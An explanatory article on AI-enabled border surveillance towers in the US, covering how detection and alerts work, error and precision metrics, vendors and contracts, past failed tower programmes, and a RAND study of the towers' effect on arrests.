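# Computer-vision surveillance towers on government borders: reliability, alert fatigue and human review

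## How a tower turns movement into an alert

Border surveillance towers are fixed or movable masts that carry cameras, and often radar, and send the images and radar data to border agents elsewhere. Governments put them in places that patrols cannot cover well, such as deserts, river banks, lake shores and, lately, open coasts. The United States has the largest documented network. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), owns it, and the main user is CBP's Border Patrol, which polices the border between official crossings. For most of the network's history, someone had to watch a screen to spot people. In an autonomous tower, software picks out people and vehicles and alerts an operator, who may be an agent or a civilian specialist.

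People disagree about that change. CBP and its suppliers say the software lets agents stop watching screens and go out into the field. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, responds that more than 20 years of government reports have found tower systems ineffective and wasteful. Neither side has many field measurements to cite. Much of the dispute is about whether a tower detects the people who are there, how often it raises an alert over a cow, and how an agent responds to the next alert after a night of false ones.

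### From movement to dispatch

An autonomous tower's radar scans for movement, a camera turns to the spot, and algorithms search the picture for people or vehicles. This is CBP's own outline, from July 2020, of how the towers should work, reprinted in San Marcos Corridor News' *Autonomous surveillance towers along the southwest border*.

The radar detects only that something moved, and where. Nobody takes part in this stage while it runs, but people decided much of it beforehand. They chose where the tower stands, which determines its viewshed, the ground that hills, buildings and vegetation don't hide from it. They may also have excluded some areas. Vendors say agencies can program the towers to skip places such as homes on private ranches, according to Axios' *San Diego's "virtual border wall"* (2023). If the two walkers stay down in the wash, stand still or cross a skipped area, or if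 the radar is broken that night, nothing further happens. On a tower without radar, a camera sweeping the ground has to detect the movement, and it can catch only what crosses its view during the sweep.

The areas a tower skips are set in its configuration and can be changed. When CBP wanted to put a tower 1.5 miles inland in San Clemente, California, the city asked for a lease that banned surveillance of neighbourhoods. According to EFF's account of the city's staff report, CBP offered to configure the tower to avoid scanning residential areas but refused to make that a contractual duty, because the system might keep tracking a smuggling event that began at sea and moved through the streets.

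Next the camera turns toward the two walkers. Its long lens covers only a narrow area, so it can't show the rest of the ground at the same time. If the radar has picked up three movements at once, the software sets the order in which the camera checks them, with no person involved, and the last may be behind a bush by the time the camera gets there.

The detector, which is image-recognition software, then analyzes the picture. In a privacy document that EFF quotes, CBP wrote that the system can determine whether an item of interest is a "human, animal, or vehicle without operator intervention". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, gives the Border Patrol's terms for these stages in its report on the northern border. "Detection" means discovering that a possible item of interest is present, and "identification" means determining whether it is human, animal,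 conveyance or unknown. A tower can therefore "identify" a person without anyone knowing who the person is. The Marshall Project (2026) notes that DHS distinguishes systems that only detect movement from those that use biometrics.

A label's accuracy depends on the images used to train the model. According to one account in Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026), the models learn from what agents have seen on the border over the past 10 or 20 years, with separate labels for cattle, people, people carrying long rifles, and people whose backpacks are "full of potential contraband". The last label is questionable because a camera can show a backpack but not what is in it.

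Image detectors of this kind generally attach a score to each label, and someone at the supplier or the agency has to choose the score above which a label becomes an alert. A low threshold catches the two walkers even when they appear as a few warm blurs, but it also produces many alerts for deer. Raising the threshold removes the deer alerts but can also cause the system to miss the walkers when conditions are poor. No setting removes both errors. Choosing the threshold is probably the most consequential human decision in the sequence, and the people who make it are nowhere near the screen when it takes effect.

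Once the walkers have a label, the software follows them from frame to frame and treats them as one event. If they pass behind a ridge and reappear, the software may fail to link the two sightings, and the operator then gets two alerts for one group. It may also make the opposite mistake and count a second group as part of the first. According to the CBP document that EFF quotes, the system stores each event under a unique identifier so that staff can replay it "for further investigation or dismissal". CBP could therefore, at least in principle, count its dismissals when assessing accuracy.

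The tower sends audible and visual alerts to a web page and a mobile application, according to a federal programme description preserved in HigherGov's *CBP - Autonomous Surveillance Towers*. The alerts need a working data link, which remote areas often lack. GAO found that in seven of the Border Patrol's eight northern sectors, poor cellular data connections had limited the use of remote imaging equipment such as ground sensors, or delayed the data it sent back. This finding was not specific to autonomous towers, but a tower that relies on the same networks would have the same problem.

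The operator looks at the image and decides whether it really shows a person and whether it is worth sending anyone. CBP leaves both decisions to people. In Construction Dive's paraphrase, agents "have the opportunity to make the final determination" on what the item is and whether it poses a threat. That wording does not establish whether they must check each alert or how much checking the rules require. An operator can accept a wrong label, dismiss a correct one, or never get to the alert. The civilian specialists who watch the feeds in the northern sectors also answer radio calls from agents and write intelligence reports, so they have less time for alerts. They may also have more than one system to watch. CBP had planned a single display for all its sensors, the Common Operating Picture, but GAO describes that programme as effectively on pause, with some autonomous towers using a software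 platform called Lattice in the meantime.

The operator reviews only the alerts that the system sends. Human review at this stage can therefore catch false alerts, but it won't catch a walker whom the radar or the detector missed unless somebody happens to be watching the raw video as well.

If the operator decides to act, agents set off, and the response then depends on people, radios and distance. According to GAO, 28 of 49 northern stations reported problems with the mobile radios that link agents to each other and to the station. If the agents find nobody, the alert may have been caused by a deer or by people who have since walked on. Scoring every such trip as a false alarm would therefore understate the detector's accuracy, while scoring every trip as a success because the picture had looked right would overstate it.

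### Names for the errors

The detector classifies objects by type, but the Border Patrol needs to know what they are doing there. When the software detects a rancher checking a fence, it correctly classifies him as a person, but the alert is useless to the Border Patrol. Correct detections and useful alerts therefore need separate terms.

| What was there | The tower gives an alert | The tower gives no alert |
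|---|---|---|
| A person or vehicle of interest to the agency | Correct alert | Miss |
| A person or vehicle of no interest, such as a resident or another agent | Nuisance alert | Miss, though a harmless one |
| An animal, moving brush, or nothing | False alarm | Correct silence |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real targets (people and vehicles) for which the system gives an alert. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are correct, meaning that a person or vehicle was there. An agency could instead count nuisance alerts, which are set off by people it does not want to stop, as incorrect. This would give a lower precision from the same records, so it is worth checking which definition a reported figure uses.

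The *base rate* is how common real targets are among everything the tower examines, and it does more to precision than most people expect. Write $s$ for sensitivity, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $b$ for the base rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose a hypothetical detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2% examines 10,000 moving things, of which 100 are people or vehicles. It gives 95 correct alerts and 198 false alarms (2% of the other 9,900), so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 32%. If the same tower were moved to a place where half of the 10,000 moving things were people or vehicles, it would give 4,750 correct alerts and 100 false alarms, and its precision would be 98%. A seller can therefore quote 98% from a busy test site while an agent on a quiet ridge complains that most alerts are false, and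 both can be right about the same software.

A false-positive rate needs a unit, because a rate per video frame is not comparable with a rate per tracked object. A cow in view for a minute might be one tracked object but appear in a great many frames. Misses are harder to count than false alarms because they leave no record. To count them, someone has to know by other means that a person was there, such as a test with role players, a second sensor or footprints. An agency can therefore estimate precision from its own files more easily than sensitivity.

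### Which towers need a watcher

CBP's older towers rely on a person to watch the camera feeds. The Border Patrol put up its first Remote Video Surveillance Systems on the northern border between 1998 and 2002. Each connects its camera directly to a workstation, and officials told GAO that they like these systems the least because someone has to monitor the feeds. A later version for the Great Lakes, in place since 2011, has day and infrared cameras and, on some towers, radar. With this equipment, the operator carries out almost the whole sequence above, noticing the movement, turning the camera, deciding what it is and keeping it in view. Software false alarms are practically nonexistent, and misses happen when a tired operator fails to notice something.

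The Integrated Fixed Towers fall somewhere in the middle. They carry radar as well as cameras, and they followed SBInet, a "virtual fence" project that DHS cancelled in 2011. DHS's privacy assessment for SBInet described a partly automatic process in which a sensor goes off and an operator zooms a camera in on the place to work out whether the cause is, say, an animal. Accounts differ on how much more the fixed towers automate. Defense Daily calls their surveillance automated and says they can classify items up to 6.2 miles (10 km) away. EFF, writing about CBP's plan to bring the fixed and remote-video towers under one programme, says the towers automatically detect and track objects up to 7.5 miles (12 km) away but only assist agents in classifying them, and only up to 3 miles (5 km) away. If EFF is right, the system can track objects for more than 4 miles beyond the range at which it can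 help agents identify them.

GAO also lists two mobile systems, the Mobile Surveillance Capability and the Mobile Video Surveillance System. Both are sensor masts on trucks, and an agent has to be in the vehicle to operate and monitor them.

Autonomous Surveillance Towers are the type of tower that generates alerts by itself. CBP tested the first four in the San Diego area in early 2018. According to Construction Dive, the *Washington Post* reported in 2020 that Anduril Industries, a Californian defence company, had won the contract for a wider rollout. The standard model is 33 feet (10 m) high, runs on renewable power, and carries radar, day and night cameras and the recognition software on board. A crew can move it within two hours. It has a shorter range than the fixed towers. Defense Daily gives 1.5 miles (2.4 km) for people and more than 2.5 miles (4 km) for vehicles, but these are stated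 ranges and may differ from those measured in haze. Border Patrol officials told GAO that nobody has to monitor the towers continuously because they send alerts.

In March 2024, only one of 12 components at the CBP centre that handles border technology was autonomous, according to records that The Markup (2024) obtained. CBP officials told GAO that they are adding autonomous capabilities to the fixed and remote-video towers, with new radars, cameras and power supplies, so a tower's family name is becoming a poor guide to whether it is autonomous. In Calexico, California, inewsource (2024) found that a remote-video tower beside a park did not use artificial intelligence at the time, although its contract allowed for changes. Residents can't tell from looking at such a tower whether a person or a program is monitoring them.

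### How many towers there are

In 2022 DHS merged four tower programmes (one fixed, one autonomous and two remote-video) into one called Integrated Surveillance Towers. GAO reported in its 2026 assessment of DHS acquisitions that the merged programme had 803 fielded towers, with about 2,300 planned by March 2034.

*An Explosion of Surveillance Towers is Coming to U.S. Borders* (Gullo, 2026) and Reason's *Homeland Security Is Spending $1 Billion on 'Autonomous' Border Surveillance Towers* both give the number of fielded towers as 830, which also appears in one sentence of GAO's assessment. The programme summary gives 803, and officials add 803 fielded towers to 1,497 new ones to get 2,300. With 830, the total would be 2,327. Two digits were almost certainly swapped in 830, so 803 is the figure to use.

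The planned number of towers has been less stable than the current count. HigherGov's undated programme description, *CBP - Integrated Surveillance Towers (IST)*, describes building or upgrading about 500 towers. The Intercept (2024) reported a planned network of over 1,000 by 2034. GAO's starting point for the current increase is a "notional" 350. Much of the growth comes from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law of July 2025. Programme officials told GAO they expected about $1 billion from it, and CBP (2026) lists $1.297 billion for the towers in its spend plan.

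Officials told GAO that all 2,300 towers are to have autonomous functions and that the 1,497 new ones are long-range models for coasts and other waters, so most of the future network will be used to detect boats. Lessons from detectors in the Arizona desert, where the background is rock and cattle cause nuisance alerts, will apply only partly over water, where there are waves, glare and recreational boats. CBP has three key performance requirements for the programme, covering detection, availability (the share of time a tower is in working order) and data transmission. GAO reports that the older towers have met all three and that testing for the future deployments has not begun.

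GAO doesn't break down today's 803 towers by family, so it is hard to say how many are autonomous, and both the government and the press use the word loosely. FedScoop reports that a White House budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would support 890 "autonomous towers", 95 of them still to be built. The other 795 nearly match GAO's total for towers of every kind, so the White House seems to be calling the whole network autonomous. Government Technology also applies the word to all of the at least 585 towers that EFF counted along the Mexican border. EFF maps towers of all types, including the Calexico mast that inewsource investigated, which has no artificial intelligence. The difference matters for any estimate of alerts, because a tower that only streams video gives staff more to watch but sends no alerts.

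### Towers elsewhere

Other governments use comparable equipment. According to EFF, the Migrant Rights Network has documented numerous Anduril towers along England's south-east coast, so the company's towers are now used to watch for small boats in the Channel as well as people on foot in Texas. Greece also uses fixed cameras and sensors on its land border with Turkey, as do South Korea along the Demilitarized Zone and Israel around the Gaza Strip.

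## The case that automated towers free agents from watching screens

CBP and the companies that build the towers argue that people are bad at watching empty land on a screen, and that an agent who spends a shift doing it can't arrest or rescue anyone. They say software should do the watching and leave people to decide how to respond to what it finds.

It is hard to dispute that people watching many camera feeds will miss some crossings. Suppose an operator has a dozen feeds and looks at each for five seconds, returning to the same one every minute. A man who takes 20 seconds to cross a gap between two patches of brush has about a 42% chance of being visible while she is looking at that feed, assuming she never tires or answers the radio. Watchers also lose interest. In 2006 Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, spent $5 million on border cameras and streamed the footage online for citizens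 to monitor. Traffic to the website dropped consistently over the next three years, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026). Agents can't stop watching as the volunteers could, but the footage is just as monotonous for them.

More cameras make this worse unless the agency also adds people to watch them. CBP plans to use ground sensors and towers instead of a wall along roughly 535 miles of rugged terrain on the 2,000-mile Mexican border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s $46 billion ‘smart wall’ races ahead on the U.S.-Mexico border* (2026). Defense One reports that several GAO reviews found DHS staffing lagging behind the growth in cameras and sensors. In 2022 CBP wrote that it preferred autonomous systems and expected them to "reduce the number of personnel required to monitor surveillance systems". CBP could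 check this prediction against its own rosters.

More recent statements are vaguer. CBP told the San Diego Union-Tribune by email that the technology lets agents "focus on enforcement, interdiction and humanitarian missions". CBP Commissioner Rodney Scott has described a goal of sending cues straight to the devices agents carry, so nobody has to sit at a fixed screen. He has also said agents can take control of a tower when they want to. Both of Scott's remarks come from Citizen Portal's *CBP defends border wall progress and autonomous tower testing, cites drug‑interdiction gains* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a hearing, so the wording may not be exact.

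CBP is also looking into automating the step after the alert. Rahman (2026), in *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border*, describes federal records about drones that could launch within five minutes of a tower alert, with a goal of three. If a deer set off an alert, a drone would make a short flight to check it, whereas today two agents might have to drive for an hour. CBP has not decided to buy any of these drones.

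### What the makers claim

On older systems, agents steer the cameras and look for people themselves. Anduril (2024) says its towers free that time for more complex work, and promises operators "decision points, not noise". A decision point is an alert that an operator can act on or dismiss, while noise means hours of footage in which nothing happens and, presumably, every movement of an animal or a bush.

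How much time the towers free depends on the number of alerts. The hypothetical detector from the previous section gave 293 alerts, 198 of them false. If it gave them all in one day, checking them at 20 seconds each would take an operator about 98 minutes. Watching a dozen feeds around the clock takes two hours of staff time per feed each day, so the detector would save only 22 minutes per tower. With 30 alerts a day, the checks would take 10 minutes, and the makers' case would be very strong. The detector would also have examined the scene far more often than an operator watching a dozen feeds, who sees each one for a twelfth of the time.

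Anduril publishes no alert counts of this kind. Its main figure, given in September 2024 and again in 2026, is "hundreds of thousands" of border crossings identified by the towers. The detector seems to work often enough to be useful, but nobody can calculate its precision without the number of false alarms. The figure also leaves out the people the towers missed. In *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance*, O'Donnell and Guo (2026) ask why the network did not find people before they died.

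When Anduril announced its 300th tower, it estimated that its towers covered about 30% of the southern land border. That would be some 600 miles, or two miles per tower. A standard tower has a stated range of 1.5 miles for people, so it could span up to three miles of border. The estimate is therefore plausible based on distance alone, but it may include ground that hills or brush hide from the camera.

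The newer Extended Range Sentry Tower stands 80 feet (24 m) high, and Anduril says it can track objects up to 7.5 miles (12 km) away, "including 5+ miles autonomously". ExecutiveBiz's *CBP Buys Over 200 Anduril Extended Range Sentry Towers in $363M Deal* (2026) makes clear that an operator has to be involved beyond the shorter distance. If the autonomy stopped at exactly 5 miles and the tower stood on a flat plain, the software would cover 44% of the area within the tower's full range, and the other 56% would still need someone at a screen.

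General Dynamics, whose information-technology business GDIT makes a competing tower, bases its claim on how the detection models were trained. Michael Wagner, the GDIT vice-president in charge of border work, told Defense One in March 2026 that a supplier had trained its models on past sightings in the local terrain. This probably helps, because a detector trained on thousands of images of cattle in Texas scrub is less likely to mistake a cow for a crouching man. But if the labelled examples are the people whom earlier operators noticed, they leave out the people those operators missed, who were presumably the hardest to see.

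Wagner also spoke as though the models could already identify a person with a long rifle or a backpack full of contraband. By June he was describing this as a goal. In FedScoop's *New AI-powered surveillance towers are coming to the southern border* (2026), he said that the software distinguishes cars, people, animals and other objects, and that over time, with help from operators, it should be able to tell whether someone is carrying a weapon or a large backpack. The June account is safer to rely on because it is later and he claims less for his own product in it.

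GDIT's towers run the recognition software on the tower itself. Because they don't need to send full-quality video to human monitors, a satellite link is enough, which should help in places with poor data connections. But staff elsewhere may then have no full-quality video to check for people the detector missed. According to ExecutiveBiz's *GDIT Secures Potential $115M CBP Contract* (2026), the software also sorts movements by threat level. CBP leaves the final judgement of threat to agents, but an agent with 40 alerts waiting will probably start with the highest-ranked ones, and so rely partly on the software to judge the threat.

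### What CBP has bought

The makers can point out that CBP tried the towers and kept buying them. Nextgov's *CBP taps Anduril for virtual border sentinel system* (2020) reported that CBP bought 56 more after the four-tower trial near San Diego in early 2018. (Anduril dates the first successful test to 2019 and counts five towers, so it may mean a later trial.) In July 2020 CBP made the towers a "program of record", which, as Defense Daily explains, moved them from a research effort to a line in the budget. CBP's previous "virtual fence" had been canceled, so starting with a few finished commercial products was a sensible precaution. The idea also had support from both parties. Jon Tester, a Democratic senator, preferred the towers to a wall because CBP could update the technology as the threats changed.

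CBP wanted 200 towers by the end of fiscal 2022, but deployment took longer than planned. When Anduril announced the 300th tower in September 2024, it said that more than 200 had gone up in the previous two years, so fewer than 100 were standing in September 2022. CBP now has more than 350 of the standard model.

In December 2025 CBP awarded Anduril a one-year, $363 million contract for more than 200 extended-range towers, or at most about $1.8 million per tower. Defense Daily reported that by June 2026 the company had delivered more than 40 and was building more than 15 a month. At 15 a month, the remaining 160 would take until spring 2027. Scott told Congress that the current difficulty was making sure vendors could get the equipment to build the towers, not signing contracts. Wagner blamed a chip shortage.

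Other suppliers work under an umbrella contract of up to $1.8 billion that CBP awarded in September 2023 to GDIT, Elbit America and Advanced Technology Systems Company. Elbit America says it began deploying autonomous long-range towers around Del Rio, Texas, in July 2025. In June 2026, GDIT (2026) announced a $71 million order, which could grow to $115 million, for towers along the southwest border. DHS planned to add AI to 148 existing camera towers during 2026.

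CBP's early repeat orders probably show that it was satisfied with the towers. The recent orders are weaker evidence, because the budget law of 2025 requires CBP to buy only autonomous towers. Some of the earlier purchases may not have been CBP's free choice either, which would make them poor evidence of what agents think of the towers. In GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), CBP officials list "directed procurement" of Anduril's towers among the causes of changes in the programme's cost and schedule.

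### The acceptance test and the autonomy test

Anduril sent a pilot of its extended-range tower to Texas in November 2023, and the tower passed CBP's acceptance test a year later. Such a test generally checks whether a product does what the buyer specified. Anduril then enlarged the team of engineers working on the "long-range autonomous capability required by Border Patrol Agents", according to the company's text in HSToday's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Set to Purchase 200 Extended Range Sentry* (2026). This could be ordinary product development, or the autonomy could have been good enough to pass but not yet good enough for the agents. Either way, the software in use today is probably not the version that passed.

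In April 2026 Scott told a House budget hearing that four vendors had passed the newer "autonomy test" and that a second round would follow in a month or two, according to FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border* (2026). He said that third-party validators and agents took part. Days later GDIT announced that CBP had certified its towers, according to Taylor's *Autonomous surveillance towers certified for U.S. border monitoring by GDIT* (2026), so GDIT is probably one of the four. The certification makes its towers eligible for money under the 2025 law. Two years earlier Anduril had called its towers the only autonomous ones that CBP had fielded at scale, so the passes suggest that CBP no longer depends on a single company.

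Neither FedScoop's account of the hearing nor GDIT's statement, which appears in HSToday's *GDIT’s Autonomous Surveillance Towers Certified by U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), gives the test's tasks, pass marks or results, and no public copy of them has turned up elsewhere. It is therefore unclear whether vendors had to detect one person walking upright across open ground at noon or a group crawling through brush in the rain.

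A pass still probably means that the towers could find, label and follow a target without an operator, and that people other than the seller saw them do it. Because agents took part, the alerts were also more likely to be usable.

Detecting every role player in a small test does not establish a tower's sensitivity. Suppose role players walked past a tower 30 times and it detected every walk. A tower with a true sensitivity of only 90% would do this about 4% of the time, because $0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$. At the usual 95% confidence level, the testers could rule out only sensitivities below about 90%. To rule out sensitivities below 99%, they would need about 300 walks without a miss. Repeated walks along the same trail on the same night would provide less information than the same number of walks under varied conditions.

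False alarms take even longer to measure, since the tower has to run for days with nobody there. At a rate of one false alarm per four-hour demonstration, a tower would give six a day and a group of 100 towers would give 600. Wagner's figure of eight miles (13 km) for the GDIT tower comes from "testing scenarios", and he said that the range varies with the site and terrain. According to Al Defaiya's *ATSC to Secure Entire US Border With Medium, Long-Range Surveillance Towers* (2024), the umbrella contract covers round-the-clock detection under "typical operating conditions", so a tower could meet its terms and still do badly in a dust storm.

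The best official evidence that the towers detect people is GAO's finding that the existing ones have met CBP's November 2021 detection requirement. GAO does not give the threshold. Its finding also covers the older remote-video towers, where the person at the screen did much of the detecting, so it is weak evidence of how well the software detects people by itself.

Nothing public indicates that any of these tests measured how much time agents save, though the case for the towers depends on it. To measure it, CBP would have to compare how many people a station kept at its screens before and after the towers arrived, and include the hours staff now spend checking alerts. Anduril says its towers have freed "thousands of hours" of agents' time. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, so taken literally, that would staff about one or two desks for a year. This seems far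 too little for 300 towers, so the company probably meant it figuratively.

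## The case that the towers are unproven

Sceptics point out that the US government has launched one network of border towers after another since 1997, and that auditors have found serious faults with each. EFF describes a cycle in which the Border Patrol introduces a programme with a catchy name, an oversight body reports a few years later that it has gone badly, and officials start again under a new name. Politicians of both parties have made similar complaints. Sceptics therefore argue that CBP, which plans to put up 1,497 more towers, should have to prove that they work.

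Some auditors found equipment that didn't work, and others found that CBP couldn't tell whether its equipment worked. EFF tends to treat all of these audits as evidence that the towers failed, but the second finding can be true of a tower that works well.

### From ISIS to SBInet

The Immigration and Naturalization Service launched the Integrated Surveillance Intelligence System (ISIS) in 1997, and CBP later inherited it. ISIS combined ground sensors and databases with early remote-video towers in places such as Calexico, California, and Nogales, Arizona. According to EFF, DHS's inspector general found that the system produced few arrests for the number of detections. It also led to "needless investigations of legitimate activity" and took up staff time, because staff had to analyse the video and check the sensor alerts themselves.

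A low number of arrests per detection doesn't by itself show that the cameras were bad, since agents may have been too far away or the operator may have called them too late. But some of the equipment was bad. Judd Gregg, a Republican senator, complained that the government had "bought cameras that didn't work".

Around 2004 CBP made ISIS part of the America's Shield Initiative, which officials said would fix the problems. Less than a year later GAO found so many unresolved issues that the programme needed a complete re-evaluation. CBP did not dispute the findings and said it was dismantling the programme to replace it with the Secure Border Initiative.

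DHS launched that initiative in November 2005. Its tower network, SBInet, would send radar and camera data to a common display that agents watched at all times, according to GAO's *Southwest Border Security* (2017). SBInet therefore still relied on people at screens, but it added a single view of a moving object's radar position and camera image.

GAO told Congress in October 2007 that radar information from the prototype, called Project 28, was taking too long to appear in the command centres and that rain was setting off the radars. In a delay of 30 seconds, for example, someone walking at 3 mph (5 km/h) covers about 40 metres. An operator who then zooms in on a 40-metre-wide strip of ground around the old position will miss them. In 2010 DHS's chief information officer wrote that Project 28 "did not perform as planned" and could not be the basis of a national system. Christopher Carney,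 a Democratic congressman, listed "a poor final product" among its failings, along with poor work by the contractor and poor management of the contract.

Testing of the later SBInet system also went badly. A GAO report quoted by EFF found that new defects were generally appearing faster than engineers could fix old ones, "a trend that is not indicative of a system that is maturing". Defect counts normally rise early in testing, when people are looking for defects, but a backlog that keeps growing as the system nears use is more worrying.

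By 2010 CBP had spent about $1 billion on SBInet and put up 15 tower systems, which covered 53 miles of Arizona's 387-mile border with Mexico, according to GAO. That is about $19 million per mile, although the total presumably includes development costs that a larger network would have spread over more miles. Forum Together's *Integrated Fixed Towers Waste Continues* gives the same mileage and nearly the same cost. GAO's figure is safer to use than EFF's $3 billion, which EFF doesn't explain and which may include planned spending that never happened.

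In January 2011 Janet Napolitano, then Secretary of Homeland Security, cancelled all future SBInet systems after assessments raised concerns about performance, cost and delays. The 15 existing systems stayed in place. In 2015 the Border Patrol asked to replace them before their expected life ran out in 2020, and when GAO did its 2017 audit, agents at one Arizona station were still recording arrests made with the systems' help. Years of continued use suggest that the towers were of some value to the Border Patrol, though an agency may also keep poor equipment because it has nothing better.

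### The Arizona plan

CBP announced its Arizona technology plan in the same month that SBInet was cancelled. Instead of one large integrated system, it would buy radars, sensors and cameras as separate programmes and match them to the terrain. The most expensive part was the Integrated Fixed Towers, which CBP bought as existing commercial products. EFF sees the plan as a repackaging of an old idea, with some justification. The main supplier, Elbit, had been a subcontractor on SBInet, and in some places crews put new equipment on an SBInet tower. But CBP did change how it bought the technology, and SBInet's failure was a good reason to make that change.

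According to GAO's *Arizona Border Surveillance Technology Plan*, DHS approved the fixed towers for production before testing began. DHS then ran a limited user test at one site in October and November 2015, although CBP intended to put towers at dozens of locations in southern Arizona. An autumn test at one site can't show how the towers perform in midsummer heat or July storms.

GAO had asked for broader tests in 2014, and DHS's own guidance says that testing should cover the conditions in which a system will operate. DHS refused, saying that its tailored tests would provide "much, if not all" of the insight GAO wanted, and CBP refused again in November 2017. The request was one of six recommendations in GAO's audit. DHS agreed with four, which GAO later closed as implemented. DHS rejected the other two, on testing and on a single schedule for the whole plan, and GAO closed them as not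 implemented.

The fixed towers also ran late, though it would be unfair to call the programme a second SBInet. By October 2017 the Border Patrol had put up 15 of 53, and the planned completion date had moved five years, to 2020. Some of the delay was unrelated to the technology, because tribal leaders had not agreed to an access road or to towers on their land, but the contractor also needed two extra months to deal with problems in the cameras and the operators' displays. The budget for buying the towers rose from $288 million to $341 million, partly because CBP began to include costs it had previously left out, while the programme's estimated lifetime cost fell by $211.5 million.

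### Arrests credited to towers that weren't there

Border Patrol agents use an "asset assist" field to record whether a tower, dog team or other asset contributed to an arrest or seizure. Gaps in these records weaken what should be the simplest evidence that towers are useful. Between fiscal year 2010 and June 2013, agents in the Tucson sector, which covers most of the Arizona border, did not record this information for 69% of arrest events. The Border Patrol made the field mandatory in June 2014.

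That filled in the blanks, but some entries were still wrong. From June 2016, stations in the Rio Grande Valley sector in south Texas credited about 500 assists to Integrated Fixed Towers, which the sector did not have. (The count runs to December in GAO's summary and to September in its main text.) GAO raised the matter with headquarters, where officials said in December 2016 that they would discuss it with the sector. Agents in the sector were still making the same error in May 2017.

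The most likely explanation is that the arrests were presumably real but agents picked the wrong kind of equipment from a list. The Border Patrol added fixed towers and several other items to that list in May 2016, and the errors that GAO describes began a month later. Officials told GAO that agents might not understand the task or might be rushing through it to get back to other work. Agents also chose "other" in nearly 16% of assists in Tucson and 23% in the Rio Grande Valley.

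In June 2017, officials said they were using the assist data only to answer requests from outside the agency, not for planning, budgeting or measuring performance. This weakens CBP's case more than the 500 entries do. By then the Border Patrol had spent more than $1 billion on border technology since 2005. GAO concluded that the Border Patrol was "not yet positioned to fully quantify the impact" of that technology on its work. This finding is about a lack of measurement and doesn't show that the towers were useless.

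CBP has since improved its records. In 2018 the Border Patrol issued a policy memo and a training video on assists, and GAO closed that recommendation as implemented. Officials said in February 2020 that the data in their performance reports were reliable. By 2022 they had shown GAO how they used such data to decide what to buy. But EFF quotes a report by DHS's inspector general from about 2020, which found that CBP still lacked "a standard process and accurate data" for assessing its technology.

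Even accurate assist records would be only partial evidence of whether the towers work. A tower can be credited with an assist even if agents were already following the group's footprints and would have made the arrest anyway. Like Anduril's count of crossings, the records also leave out false alarms and misses. In October 2014, an internal review of truck-mounted radar and camera masts recommended that future surveillance systems let staff extract data on actual performance.

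### Fewer arrests where the fixed towers went up

In March 2016 CBP certified that the fixed towers met its operational requirements, based on test results and feedback from agents in Nogales. It did not publish an estimate of the towers' effect on arrests. Treyger, Robbins and colleagues tried to produce one in *Modeling the Impact of Border-Enforcement Measures* (2020). DHS paid for the study, and they worked for a research centre that RAND, a policy research organisation, runs for DHS.

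The Border Patrol divides the southwest border into about 700 zones. The researchers counted monthly arrests in the 573 zones that had any over the 76 months ending in March 2019, and noted when towers arrived. They treated a zone as covered if at least 30% of it lay within a tower's detection radius. This definition is generous because the radius doesn't account for hills. They also had to approximate the radius for the fixed towers.

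Their main method compares changes over time in zones with and without towers. In their example, monthly arrests rise from 50 to 60 in a zone with no tower and from 30 to 45 in a zone that gets one. The method credits the tower with five extra arrests:

$$(45-30)-(60-50)=5$$

The calculation assumes that both zones would have followed the same trend without the tower. This is doubtful at the border because the agency sends towers where traffic is growing, and surges often subside on their own.

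The simplest version of the model estimated that arrests in fixed-tower zones were 49% lower than they would otherwise have been. When the researchers let each Border Patrol sector follow its own yearly trend, the estimate fell to 27%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 34%. When they compared only zones within the Tucson sector, it was 20.5%. The estimate shrinks as the comparison becomes fairer, so part of the original 49% probably came from a general decline in Tucson, but some reduction remains in every version. The researchers warn that this kind of model tends to understate uncertainty.

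The fixed towers arrived in five batches, covering 27 zones. As a check, they built an artificial comparison zone for each batch from a weighted mixture of zones without towers, where arrests had followed the same path before the towers arrived. Arrests were 36% lower than in the comparison zone about two years after the first batch and 59% lower within six months of the last. The differences for the other three batches were not statistically significant.

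For other equipment, the results differed: there was moderate evidence that arrests rose under tethered surveillance balloons and weak evidence that they rose near the newer remote-video towers. EFF fairly presents the second result as a failure to show that these towers help, but Treyger and colleagues stress that their inconsistent results do not show that there was no effect.

### What a fall in arrests can mean

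The RAND researchers counted arrests but had no reliable count of the people who crossed, so they could not calculate the share whom agents caught. Defense One (2026) therefore goes further than the data when it reports the study as finding that towers in certain places "hindered the ability of agents to apprehend people".

Suppose 1,000 people cross a zone in a year and agents arrest 500 of them. After a tower goes up, arrests fall by 27%, to 365. That drop could have several quite different explanations.

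| | Crossings | Share arrested | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tower | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Many people avoid the zone, and the tower helps agents catch more of the rest | 608 | 60% | 365 |
| Some people avoid the zone, and the tower doesn't help agents with the rest | 730 | 50% | 365 |
| Nobody avoids the zone, and agents catch fewer | 1,000 | 36.5% | 365 |

In the last case, the tower would have made things worse. This could happen if managers treated the tower as a replacement for agents and moved them elsewhere, though it is hard to see how a camera could do it directly. The RAND researchers thought it unlikely that the Border Patrol would systematically pull agents out of places where it detected a lot of traffic. They concluded there was strong evidence of deterrence, by which they meant that people avoided the zones the towers covered.

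They had some support for this from outside the data. A senior CBP official in Tucson told them that migrants had begun to "walk around the viewshed". They also cite a 2018 *Los Angeles Times* story in which a fixed tower spotted a group near Nogales. A smuggler's lookout with binoculars noticed, phoned the group and told them to go back to Mexico. No arrest followed, so the incident would not appear in a count of arrests, even though the tower had done what CBP wanted.

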